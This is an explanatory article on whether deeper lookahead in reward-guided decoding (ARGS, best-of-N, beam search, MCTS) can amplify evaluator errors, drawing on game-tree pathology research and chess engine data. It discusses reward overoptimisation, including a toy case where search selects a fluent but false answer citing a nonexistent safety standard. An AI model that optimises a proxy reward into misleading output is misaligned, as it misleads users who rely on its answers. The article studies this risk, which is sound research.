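# Can deeper lookahead make reward-guided decoding less aligned?

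## How reward-guided decoding looks ahead

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model's output during generation without changing the model itself. A second program, the evaluator, scores possible continuations, and the decoding procedure keeps those with high scores. Developers use it to make text more helpful, less toxic or more often correct. Some versions score each continuation as it stands. Others first generate some of the text that would follow and score that, much as a chess program plays out a few moves before it rates the current one. In games, researchers have found that a deeper search can choose worse moves than a shallow one with the same evaluator, a result known as lookahead pathology. This is a reason to doubt the expectation that looking ahead leads to better-informed choices in decoding.

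### From next-token probabilities to guided text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a decoding rule uses those probabilities to choose one. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes the two standard rules. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

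Developers usually bring a language model's text closer to what people want by retraining the model. They first train a reward model, a network that scores a response with a single number, on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. They then adjust the language model's weights until its responses score well. Reward-guided decoding instead leaves the original model (the base model) unchanged and uses the reward model during generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides these methods into those that choose among complete responses and those that alter the next-token probabilities.

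Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, gave the token-level version a very simple form. At each step their program takes the k most probable next tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, and computes:

score = base model's score for the token + w × reward of the text including that token

It then keeps the token with the highest total, or samples from the k candidates according to their totals. The weight w sets how much the reward counts, and at w = 0 the method is ordinary decoding. The main experiments used k = 10 and w = 1.5. Picking the highest total each time is called greedy guidance, and the reward model scores the text only up to the candidate token.

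### The methods on one small tree

All the responses a model could give to a prompt form a tree, with partial texts at the forks and complete responses at the ends. Suppose a user finds an old climbing rope in the garage and asks if it is still safe. The base model can open with A ("That depends on its age and wear") or B ("Ropes like that last for a very long time"). Each opening has two possible second sentences, and each of those has two possible third sentences. The base model gives both options at every fork the same probability. The evaluator's scores, all invented, are in brackets.

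| Opening | Second sentence | Complete responses |
|---|---|---|
| A (6) | A1 (6.5) | A1x (6), A1y (7) |
| A (6) | A2 (5.5) | A2x (6), A2y (5) |
| B (5) | B1 (4) | B1x (3), B1y (4) |
| B (5) | B2 (5) | B2x (2), B2y (9) |

Greedy guidance compares 6 with 5 and chooses A, then compares 6.5 with 5.5 and chooses A1. It finishes with A1y, which scores 7, without evaluating the completion that scores 9.

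Best-of-N samples N complete responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, without using the partial scores. It returns B2y whenever B2y is in the sample. The chance of this is 41% with N = 4 and 88% with N = 16.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the general form, in which each of k surviving texts gets n possible next steps and the procedure cuts the resulting nk candidates back to k. With k = 2 on the rope tree, both openings survive the first round. The second round has four candidates, of which beam search keeps A1 (6.5) and A2 (5.5), discarding everything that began with B. It returns A1y, the same text as greedy guidance.

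A rollout is a continuation that the program generates only to score an earlier step. To choose between A and B, the program can let the base model finish the response once from each opening and compare the two final scores. With one random rollout per opening, the program picks B a quarter of the time, when the rollout from B happens to land on the 9. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, added rollouts to beam search on mathematics problems. Their lookahead search extends each candidate by up to k further steps at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable token. It then uses the score at the end of the extension as the candidate's score. Ordinary beam search is the case k = 0. They expected a larger k to make the scores more accurate, provided the evaluator itself is accurate.

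Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its effort unevenly. It came out of computer Go, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, note that the version for language models drops the opposing player. Each trial has four phases. The program walks down the tree to a promising node it has not yet explored, adds that node's possible continuations, obtains a score for the node, and passes the score back up to every node on the path. The rule for the walk has to balance what looks good against what has had little attention. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, choose at each fork the option a with the largest

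Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the option's running value, p(a) its probability under the language model, N the number of visits to the fork, n(a) the number of visits to the option, and c a constant. An option with a poor value still gets a turn once its rivals have had many. When the trials are over, the program picks the next token by visit counts and builds a new tree for the token after that.

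### Three meanings of depth

Papers on search use "depth" for at least three quantities. Lookahead depth is the number of steps the program generates beyond the current one before choosing. The number of pruning rounds is how many times the program discards candidates by score during one response. The third is the length of the response, which can do damage even without lookahead.

| Method | What the evaluator scores | Lookahead depth | Pruning rounds on the rope tree |
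|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy guidance | Partial texts, until the last step | 0 | 3 |
| Best-of-N | Complete responses only | To the end | 1 |
| Beam search | Partial texts, then complete responses | 0 | Up to 3 |
| Lookahead search | The text k steps past each candidate | k | Up to 3 |
| MCTS | Partial texts at the leaves, or complete rollouts | Varies by branch | 3 |

In their experiments, Snell and colleagues allowed up to 40 rounds of beam expansion, but the longest lookahead they tried was three steps.

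The number of pruning rounds also has a strong effect. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proposed a blockwise method that samples K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats from there. If the block is as long as the response, this is best-of-K. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared blocks of 16 tokens with whole responses of 256, or sixteen rounds with one. With only four candidates per round, the blockwise methods earned higher rewards than best-of-16. They can also move much further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues measured this drift as KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) and showed that it is at most ln K − (K − 1)/K per block. Sixteen rounds of best-of-four can therefore drift by up to about 10.2, while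 a single round of best-of-16 can drift by up to about 1.8. Mudgal and colleagues kept their own comparisons below 10 because they expected serious overfitting to the reward beyond that.

Small evaluator errors add up over long outputs. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy case in which the model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the only requirement is to avoid *c*. The evaluator is perfect except that it overrates any partial string ending in *a* by a small fraction ε. A program that samples letter by letter with these scores still avoids *c*, but it writes too many *a*'s. For a string of H letters, the gap between its output distribution and the correct one grows at least in proportion to ε√H, until it is about as large as it can be. By that formula, a 1% error over 10,000 letters is as bad as a 10% error over 100.

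Deeper lookahead usually makes the search wider too. A tree with b options at each of d steps has up to b^d leaves, the endpoints that the evaluator scores. (Looking k steps past the current one makes d = k + 1.) The rope tree has 2³ = 8 leaves, and ten options over five steps would give 100,000. No decoder scores that many. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists typical settings for mathematics of 8 to 20 steps and 16 to 128 rollouts, while a tree with only two options per step has about a million leaves at depth 20. Still, a deeper search of this kind generally picks its winner from more scores, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies this tendency, called maximisation bias, in beam search. So when a deeper search does worse, the extra width may be the cause. Snell and colleagues' lookahead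 search avoids this confusion because it adds one rollout per candidate, which keeps the number of leaves the same whatever k is.

### What kind of evaluator

The rope tree example supplied the partial scores. In practice they are hard to get, because most reward models learn only from complete responses. The standard training method, the Bradley–Terry loss, pushes the score of the preferred response above that of the rejected one but does not constrain the scores of unfinished texts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model trained this way can give a partial text any score. In the paper's extreme example, every partial text scores 0 and every complete one scores correctly. That model fits the training data, yet greedy guidance with it has no effect until the last token. Best-of-N would still work with the same model,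 and so would rollouts that run to the end of the response, which is one of the clearer reasons for wanting lookahead.

A value function is designed to score unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues define the value of a partial text as the average final reward when the base model completes it, and they train a network to predict that average. An exact value function would score opening A at 6 and opening B at 4.5. Greedy guidance and beam search can use a good value function to compare partial texts sensibly, and MCTS can use one to score a leaf without finishing the text, as Liu and Cohen's program does.

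Process reward models (PRMs) score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mainly divides them into those that estimate the chance that a step will lead to the right final answer and those that judge whether the step itself is correct. The two can disagree, because a correct step may not lead to the right answer. PRMs of the first kind are value functions, and Snell and colleagues trained theirs this way, from rollouts. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for scoring how much a step changes the chance of success. It gives the example of a beam search that keeps a harmful step only because the text before it was strong, and drops a text that was improving.

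A PRM can also be used to score only finished solutions. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) use MCTS this way, having the language model finish each trial and then averaging the PRM's scores for the finished solutions. They distinguish the case where a PRM ranks intermediate steps correctly, so that greedy choice would be enough, from the case where its scores are meaningful only for complete solutions.

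### Maximum and average backup

Once the leaves have scores, a rule called the backup turns them into a score for each current option. Maximum backup gives each option the best score found beneath it, so A gets 7, B gets 9, and the search chooses B. Average backup, applied to the same leaves with the same evaluator, gives A 6 and B 4.5, so the search chooses A.

Researchers disagree about whether to score a partial text by the average or the maximum reward of its possible endings. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for the maximum in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. In their example, one partial text has two equally likely endings, worth 6 and −6, while another leads to a certain 4. Averaging scores the first text at 0, which steers the decoder away from the best available response. They add that it makes little sense to improve a base model with a value that depends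 on that model's own habits. Their argument is good if the decoder will go on to find the ending worth 6 and if that score is accurate. However, a decoder that chooses the first text and then samples freely ends up at −6 half the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues use an intermediate rule, β × ln(average of e^(reward/β)), which approaches the maximum when β is small and the average when β is large. At β = 1, opening A scores 6.2 and B scores 7.6. At β = 10, A scores 6.0 and B scores 4.9, so changing β alone changes which opening is preferred. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues find that practice varies by task, with averages or sums used in mathematics, the maximum for code that a program can test, and the minimum where an answer is only as good as its weakest retrieved fact.

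MCTS usually averages over its own visits, which concentrate on whatever has scored well. Suppose it has visited B1x, B1y and B2x once each and B2y seven times. The average for B is then 7.2, higher than any single score under A. A long MCTS run with average backup may therefore behave much more like a maximising search than the word "average" suggests. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, made such a shift explicit with a backup that moves from averaging towards the best line of play for each side as the number of simulations grows. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) states that averaging underestimates a node's value and taking the maximum overestimates it.

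### Proxy reward, true reward and harm from depth

All the scores so far are proxy rewards, the numbers that the search tries to maximise. The true reward measures what the designers want. Suppose the evaluator is right about seven of the eight responses on the rope tree, but B2y is a fluent, reassuring answer that cites a safety standard that doesn't exist. The evaluator gives it 9, and a climbing instructor would give it 1. Greedy guidance returns A1y, which has a true reward of 7. A search that scores all eight endings and backs up the maximum returns B2y, which has a proxy reward 2 points higher than A1y's but a true reward 6 points lower.

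Nobody can measure true reward directly, so experiments use stand-ins: human judgement, checks of whether an answer is correct, or a stronger reward model that the search does not use. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made the last of these standard by comparing "proxy" reward models with a "gold" one. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the gold model, which supplies the preferences they learn from, has 70 billion. The reward a paper reports may come from the same model that guided the decoding. For example, Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS raised average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but they computed that average with the reward model that ARGS used for guidance. They also used GPT-4 as a separate judge, and it rated the guided text as better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons.

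Here, deeper lookahead makes decoding less aligned when it returns text with lower true reward than a shallower search with the same evaluator, even if its proxy reward is higher. The comparison uses averages over many prompts, since any method will do badly on some. If B2y's true reward were also 9, the same exhaustive search would be the better method by 2 points, but all the information available to the decoder would be the same.

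Deeper search can do this kind of harm and still be better than no search. On the rope tree, the exhaustive search earns a true reward of 1, which is worse than both greedy guidance, at 7, and sampling from the base model, which averages 4.25. But if B2y had a true reward of 5, the exhaustive search would beat plain sampling, which would then average 4.75, and still fall short of greedy guidance.

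A deeper search can also fail to improve results enough to justify its extra compute. Snell and colleagues count a lookahead search with N candidates and k extra steps as N × (k + 1) samples, so on a budget of 256 samples, a search with k = 3 gets only 64 candidates, while plain beam search gets 256. If the deeper search does worse, the lookahead itself may have hurt, or the search may just have had fewer candidates to choose from. Showing that depth caused the harm requires a comparison that fixes the number of candidates and varies only k.

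## The case that deeper search amplifies evaluator errors

Researchers first found lookahead pathology in two-player games. Around 1980, two computer scientists independently calculated how often a search with a fixed evaluator makes mistakes, and both found more mistakes at greater depth. Their arguments show how a search that compares options and keeps the best can turn a few errors at the leaves into many at the root, where the move is chosen.

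### Minimax and the benefit of depth in chess

Most game programs choose moves by minimax. One player, MAX, wants a high score and the other, MIN, wants a low one. The program generates the possible sequences of moves to some depth, scores the final positions with its evaluator, and works backwards. A position where MAX is to move gets the highest score among its successors, and a position where MIN is to move gets the lowest. Programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a single move by one player.

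Kaindl's *Minimaxing* (1988) gives a three-ply example with eight leaves in four pairs: (3, −2), (4, 9), (−2, −1) and (4, −5). MAX moves last and picks the higher value in each pair, which gives 3, 9, −1 and 4. MIN moves second and picks the lower value from each half of the tree, which gives 3 and −1. MAX therefore starts with the move worth 3. This procedure backs up maximums, except that at every second level an opponent picks the minimum.

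If the leaves are finished games with known results, minimax finds a perfect move. Chess programs can't search that far, so they stop after a few moves and use estimates. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) traces this shortcut to a suggestion by Norbert Wiener in 1948. The original theory didn't guarantee that it would work with rough estimates, but in practice it worked very well. Kaindl describes a tournament that Ken Thompson held between versions of his chess program BELLE that differed only in search depth. Each extra ply added about 250 points on the Elo chess rating scale. The three-ply version rated 1091 and the eight-ply version 2320, which beat the seven-ply version by 16½ to 3½.

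### Beal's error calculation

Beal wanted to calculate how large this benefit should be. In his model, first published in 1980, every position has b possible moves and is either won or lost for the player about to move. A position is lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent, and otherwise it is won. The evaluator labels each leaf "won" or "lost" and is wrong with a small probability p, independent of the leaf's true value and of errors on other leaves. The proportion of lost positions, k, is the same at every level of the tree.

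With two moves per position, this last assumption determines k. A position is lost only if both successors are won for the opponent, which has probability (1 − k)² if their true values are independent. Solving k = (1 − k)² gives k ≈ 0.382. There are then three cases for a one-ply search.

| Successors, from the opponent's side | True value of the position | Frequency | The backed-up value is wrong if | Probability of error |
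|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both won | Lost | 38.2% | Either label is wrong | About 2p |
| One won, one lost | Won | 47.2% | The label on the lost one is wrong | About p |
| Both lost | Won | 14.6% | Both labels are wrong | p², negligible |

The average is 0.382 × 2p + 0.472 × p, or about 1.24p. A one-ply search is therefore wrong about 24% more often than the evaluator alone.

Most of the damage comes from lost positions. The player has no good move, but the search takes whichever move looks best, so if the evaluator mistakenly scores even one successor as won, the position looks won. More moves provide more chances for such a mistake. This is maximisation bias with only two possible scores, won and lost.

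The calculation for the next ply starts from these new error rates. They are no longer the same for lost and won positions, so the two need separate tracking. Let u be the error rate on lost positions and v the error rate on won positions. One ply further up, they become:

u′ = 1 − (1 − v)²

v′ = 0.764 × u(1 − v) + 0.236 × u²

The weights in the second line are the proportions of won positions that have one winning move (76.4%) and two (23.6%). Starting with a leaf error rate of 1%, the formulas give:

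| Plies searched | Error on lost positions | Error on won positions | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.99% | 0.76% | 1.23% |
| 2 | 1.51% | 1.52% | 1.52% |
| 3 | 3.01% | 1.14% | 1.86% |
| 4 | 2.27% | 2.30% | 2.29% |
| 6 | 3.39% | 3.46% | 3.43% |
| 8 | 4.99% | 5.17% | 5.10% |

Eight plies of search multiply the evaluator's error rate by about five, and the rate grows faster in wider trees. For small error rates, Beal's factor per ply is bk/(1 − k), or 1.62 for five moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. With forty moves, four plies multiply the error rate by about 63, so an error rate of one in 10,000 at the leaves would become 0.6% at the root. Each extra ply also adds leaves, so the effects of looking further and comparing more scores cannot be separated in this model.

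The frequencies in the first table assume that the true values of the two successors are independent, so whether one move is good doesn't change the probability that the other is. The error probabilities assume that the evaluator's mistakes on the two successors are independent too. Suppose instead that the evaluator always misjudges both successors or neither. The search is then wrong in the first case with probability p instead of 2p. It is never wrong in the second, because swapping the labels still leaves one move that looks winning. In the third, it is wrong with probability p. The average falls to 0.53p, so one-ply search would nearly halve the error rate. Kaindl, reviewing the models published up to 1988, concludes that deeper minimax makes results worse only if the true values or the evaluator's errors are independent.

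Beal called his result "disappointing". Fixed-depth search clearly helped chess programs, so he took the result as a sign that the model had missed something about real games, and he listed six possible explanations. One was that the model measures how accurately search values the current position, when it should measure how well search chooses a move. An inaccurate value does no harm if the best move still ranks first.

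### Nau's theorem about choosing moves

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) independently studied the choice of move. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has m moves that keep a win and n that lose it. The evaluator returns a whole number from 0 to some maximum, and its errors are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere.

With m right moves and n wrong ones, a player who picks at random chooses a right move with probability m/(m + n). Nau proved that minimax's chance of choosing a right move approaches this same value as the search gets deeper, for almost every distribution of errors and all but a finite number of combinations of m and n. With one right move and one wrong one, that chance approaches 1/2. The result holds as long as the search stops before the end of the game, where it would find the true values.

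This happens because deeper searches more often give every move the same backed-up score, leaving the program to choose at random. Beal's model shows how such ties can arise even with a good evaluator. With a 1% error rate and two moves per position, the evaluator labels 38.4% of leaves as lost, when the true figure is 38.2%. Each ply multiplies the discrepancy by about 1.24 and reverses its direction. After 30 plies, it is so large that more than 99% of the positions at that level have the same label. The label then depends almost entirely on the search depth rather than the position.

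Nau suspected that most game trees tend towards pathology but that other features of most games override this tendency, and he did not conclude that chess programs would play better with less search. Later work tried to identify the overriding features.

### Pearl's board-splitting games

Both models relied on assumptions about how the evaluator's errors behave. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a playable game with a natural evaluator. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search algorithms, not to make search fail.

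These games, which became known as P-games, start with a board of squares that each contain a 1 or a 0 at random. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square remains. If it contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau set the probability of a 1 at 0.382, the same number as Beal's k, because at any other value one of the players is almost certain to have a forced win in a long game. His evaluator counts the 1s left on the board, and a higher count makes the player who moves last more likely to win.

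Nau calculated exactly how often minimax picks the winning move when one half of the board wins and the other loses. These are his results with fifteen moves left:

| Search depth in plies | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 58.8% | 56.8% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 50.1% | 100% |

The jump at fourteen plies occurs because the search reaches boards of two squares, where the count determines the winner. Up to that point, searching deeper made the choice almost steadily worse. In games of seven moves or fewer, deeper search generally helped.

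These figures also count against a common explanation for the success of chess programs, that positions nearer the end of a game are easier to evaluate. Late positions are much easier to evaluate in P-games too. A one-ply search that scores boards with two moves left chooses correctly 94.7% of the time. The thirteen-ply search also scores boards with two moves left, but after thirteen plies of minimax it chooses correctly only 50.1% of the time. According to Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (1983), Pearl showed that for one class of games the evaluator's error has to fall by more than half with each extra ply to avoid pathology.

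Pearl concluded from this work that "error amplification due to minimaxing is an established fact", in a 1983 statement quoted by Kaindl. On this view, the effect also occurs in chess programs, but they improve with depth because something else outweighs it. Kaindl disagrees because he thinks the independence assumptions are unrealistic for chess. The BELLE results alone cannot settle the matter because they measure only the net effect of deeper search.

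### Pathology at large branching factors

The theorem in Nau's 1983 paper covers any tree with the same number of moves, b, at every position. It also allows the evaluator's scores to be related to one another, up to a limit. Let c be the lowest probability, over all positions, that the evaluator gives its top score. Let r be a number such that, whatever scores the other positions at the same level receive, a position's probability of getting the top score never drops below 1/r of its usual value. Nau calls this number a dependence bound. He proved that if

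c/r > w(b)

then the probability that all moves tie approaches 1 as the search gets deeper. The threshold w(b) is the solution of x = (1 − x)^b, which is Beal's k again. It is 0.382 for two moves, 0.165 for ten and 0.056 for fifty, and it keeps falling towards zero as b grows. So every evaluator with a positive c and a dependence bound becomes pathological once there are enough moves. For example, if each position has at least a 20% chance of the top score and r is 2, then 22 moves are enough.

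The requirement that c be positive is a strong one. Even a hopeless position must have some chance of the top score, which is plausible for an evaluator with only a few possible scores but much less so for one that makes fine distinctions. Nau's P-game evaluator fails the requirement, because a lost board can never consist entirely of winning squares. He simulated P-games anyway, with 3,200 games for each combination of game length and branching factor, and found pathology at the larger branching factors. With six moves left, the proportion of correct choices was:

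| Moves per position | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.9% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 64.1% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| 6 | 61.9% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 56.5% |

Deeper search helps when each position has two moves and hurts when it has four or six. However, Nau found no pathology at any branching factor he tried in a second family of games, where neighbouring positions tend to be similar in strength. A large branching factor alone is therefore not enough to make deeper search harmful. Branching factor would still matter for decoding if the result carried over, since a language model has many thousands of possible next tokens, although decoders usually consider only a few.

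### Monte Carlo tree search with a critical rate

All these results are about minimax, which passes up the single highest or lowest score. MCTS usually averages scores, and it would be reasonable to hope that averaging cancels errors out. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, investigated whether MCTS can also choose worse moves when it has more time. They used UCT, the most common version, which follows the option with the largest

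average score + c × √(ln N / n)

where N and n again count the visits to the fork and to the option. (For the opponent's moves, the scores change sign.) The exploration constant c, unrelated to Nau's c, controls how evenly the program spreads its visits.

P-games are hard to use for this purpose because the program has to keep the whole board in memory, which limits the size of the game. Nguyen and Ramanujan designed the critical win-loss game, which a program can generate from the top down as it searches. Every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move has already lost, all the successors are also losses for that player. If the player to move is winning, one successor chosen at random keeps the win, and each of the others is a loss for that player with probability γ, the critical rate. When γ = 0 no move turns a win into a loss, and when γ = 1 every winning position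 has exactly one winning move.

To see whether high critical rates occur in real games, they used the engine Stockfish to estimate the rate for chess positions, treating the result of a 20-ply search as the truth. About 40–50% of the positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Among positions 36 plies into a game, most rates were either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

Their theorem says that at γ = 1, a search of N nodes will show lookahead pathology if

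c ≥ √(N³ / (2 ln N))

and that this is true even if the evaluator is perfect. A constant this large makes UCT ignore the scores and fill in the tree level by level. The good move and the bad move then lead to subtrees with increasingly similar proportions of wins. With two moves per position, for instance, 6 of the 16 positions four levels below the good move are wins for the player choosing at the top, compared with 5 of 16 below the bad move. Ten levels down, the figures are 342 and 341 out of 1,024. Most nodes in a full tree are near the bottom, so they dominate the average, and an unfinished bottom level can easily hide such a small difference. A one-ply search with the same perfect evaluator would always choose correctly. The fault here lies in averaging over moves that no competent player would make.

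The theorem requires a much larger c than is ordinarily used. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard UCT formula has c = √2, or about 1.4. The theorem requires c to be at least 330 for a search of 100 nodes and about 233,000 for a search of 10,000. A program that keeps c fixed therefore moves further from meeting the requirement as it searches more, and c = 1.4 does not meet it at any search size. Nguyen and Ramanujan expect a tighter bound is possible, because their experiments showed pathology at much lower values of c.

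Those experiments are better evidence about practical search. The main ones used games 50 moves deep, critical rates of 0.9 and 1, three branching factors and five exploration constants. To imitate a realistic evaluator, Nguyen and Ramanujan drew each position's score at random from the scores Stockfish gives, without search, to won or lost chess positions. For every setting, they generated 500 games and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations. They then divided the accuracy of each longer search by the accuracy at 10 iterations, so a result below 1 meant that more search led to worse choices.

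At γ = 1, pathology appeared for every exploration constant, branching factor and evaluator tested. At γ = 0.9, it was clearest with many moves per position and a large exploration constant, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. The formula for the proportion of wins may explain part of this. With two moves per position, the difference between the good and bad subtrees halves at every level when γ = 1, but shrinks by only a quarter when γ = 0.5.

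In the extended version of the paper, Nguyen and Ramanujan report that the effect persisted at γ = 1 in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep and, with minor exceptions, when the scores came from an engine for the board game Othello. With perfect evaluations it appeared only at high exploration constants, so at lower constants the evaluator's errors seem to matter. Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 or more. However, UCT showed little or no pathology in P-games, although Nau had found that minimax gets worse with depth in those games. The games in these tests were fairly small, at most 20 moves deep with two options per position or 8 moves deep with five.

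The study shows that a search that averages can still get worse with more effort, even without an extreme exploration constant. But the program drew every score separately, so the evaluator's errors were as independent as in Beal's model. A critical rate of 1 also makes every winning position in the game as unforgiving as the sharpest ones in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test UCT in a real game, and they leave it to future work to find out whether it behaves the same way there.

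## The case that deeper search corrects evaluator errors

Beal's and Nau's models predict that a chess program with an imperfect evaluator will play worse the further ahead it searches. But for decades, chess programs have played better with deeper search. BELLE, an early example, gained about 250 Elo points per ply. Researchers therefore looked for properties of real games that the models had left out, and found several, some of which have counterparts in text.

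### Gains from depth in modern chess engines

Recent versions of Stockfish score positions with a neural network, which makes their evaluator a learned one, like a reward model. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, has results from matches between version 17 and version 14, both of which use such a network. In some matches the older version had extra thinking time. Each match ran to more than 70,000 games. With equal time, version 17 led by about 165 Elo points, and the extra time cut that lead by these amounts:

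| Time given to version 14 | Short games (10 seconds each, plus 0.1 per move) | Longer games (60 seconds each, plus 0.6 per move) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 124 points | 76 points |
| 6 times as much | 158 points | 101 points |
| 8 times as much | 183 points | 118 points |

The matches varied time, not depth, but the wiki's position counts can be used to convert time roughly to depth. From the starting position, version 14 examines 2.1 million positions to reach a depth of 20 plies and 37.9 million to reach 30, or about a third more for each ply. Quadrupling the time therefore adds about five plies, each worth about 25 points in the short games and 16 in the longer ones. These figures are not comparable with BELLE's 250, because an engine that needs only a third more positions per ply must be skipping most of the possible moves.

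The gain from quadrupling the time shrinks in longer games, but how much depends on the measure. The wiki also compares engines by the ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost, which depends less on the choice of openings. By that measure, the gain falls by about 15% between the short and longer games, instead of 39%.

Widening the search also helped. In a test with depth fixed at 18 plies, Stockfish gained 64 points when it had to find the five best moves instead of one, which forced it to examine more alternatives. If minimax amplifies the network's errors in chess, some other effect outweighs the damage at every setting in these tests.

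### Related values in nearby positions

The pathology models treat the true values of a position's successors as independent. A chess move leaves most of the board unchanged, so a player who has one good move often has several. Beal built this into a later model by making all the successors equal in value at a fraction of the positions, as Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) recount in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*.

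The effect is easy to calculate for the two-move game of the previous section. Suppose that at half of the positions both successors have the same true value, and at the other half their values are independent. The evaluator still makes independent errors on 1% of the leaves. The error rate at the root is then:

| Plies searched | All successors independent | Successors alike at half of the positions |
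|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.23% | 1.12% |
| 2 | 1.52% | 0.89% |
| 4 | 2.29% | 0.78% |
| 6 | 3.43% | 0.69% |
| 8 | 5.10% | 0.61% |

A won position with two winning moves looks lost only if the evaluator gets both wrong. Such positions make up 24% of won positions when successors are independent and 56% in the second version, which is enough for the corrections to outweigh the new mistakes. The corrections start to outweigh the mistakes when successors are alike at about 42% of positions.

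Luštrek's model in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* builds in the similarity more directly. It starts with a value of 0 at the root, gives each successor its parent's value plus a random change, and adds random errors at the leaves. In nearly every setting, deeper search did not worsen the choice of move, except when the permitted range of values was too narrow for successors to spread out around their parents. To test whether chess fits the model, Luštrek compared the scores of 450,000 positions from a game played by the program Crafty with the scores of their successors. The differences formed roughly the bell-shaped curve that the model assumes.

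That check used Crafty's own evaluator, so it shows that the evaluator's scores change gradually from move to move, but not that the true values do. An evaluator that mostly counts pieces would produce the same curve even in positions where one careless move loses the game. Pearl doubted that positions in real games depend on each other strongly enough to explain why those games don't show pathology.

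### Early endings and exact scores

Pearl's own explanation was that real games contain traps, lines of play that end early. The score at a checkmate is exact, and a deeper search reaches more checkmates. The average leaf score therefore becomes more reliable even if the evaluator doesn't improve. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a proof that a pathological tree stops being pathological once each position has more than a certain chance of ending the game.

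Beal's error factors show roughly how large that chance must be. With two moves per position, errors grow by a factor of 1.24 per ply, so exact scores must remove at least 19% of them at each level to stop the growth. With forty moves, the factor is 2.82 and the share is 65%. These figures assume that finished positions are won and lost in the usual proportions. Far fewer than 65% of the positions in a chess tree are finished games. The explanation is more plausible if traps include blunders, such as giving away the queen, after which almost any evaluator is right about who is winning.

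Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested the idea on Pearl's board-splitting game, in which every line of play has the same length. Some boards are still certain wins. If a board has a complete row of 1s, the player who cuts horizontally can keep that row at every turn, and the opponent's vertical cuts only shorten it. Abramson took Nau's evaluator, which counts the 1s, and added a check for rows and diagonals of 1s and columns of 0s, scoring them as certain wins or losses. A player with deeper lookahead then played 100 random games per setting against one who saw only the next move. In every case where the original evaluator was pathological, the modified one was not. The change also helped where there was no pathology. In one twelve-level game, the player looking ahead to level ten won 90 games out of 100 with the modified evaluator and 66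 with the original.

A hundred games per setting is a small sample, and the new evaluator is both more accurate overall and exact in places, so the experiment can't show whether the general accuracy or the exact scores removed the pathology. Stockfish allows a different test, because chess engines can consult tables that give the exact result of every position with up to six pieces. According to the Stockfish wiki, these tables added about 15 Elo points to versions 6 to 11 but only 2.7 to version 15. Exact endgame scores therefore account for very little of a modern engine's strength, although the search still recognises checkmates without the tables.

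### Real-valued scores and realistic errors

In Beal's model the evaluator is as likely to misjudge a hopeless position as a balanced one. Luštrek, Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams thought this was the real flaw. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* summarises their alternative, which keeps the rest of Beal's model but makes each position's true value a real number. The evaluator's score is that value plus normally distributed noise. With that change the pathology disappears.

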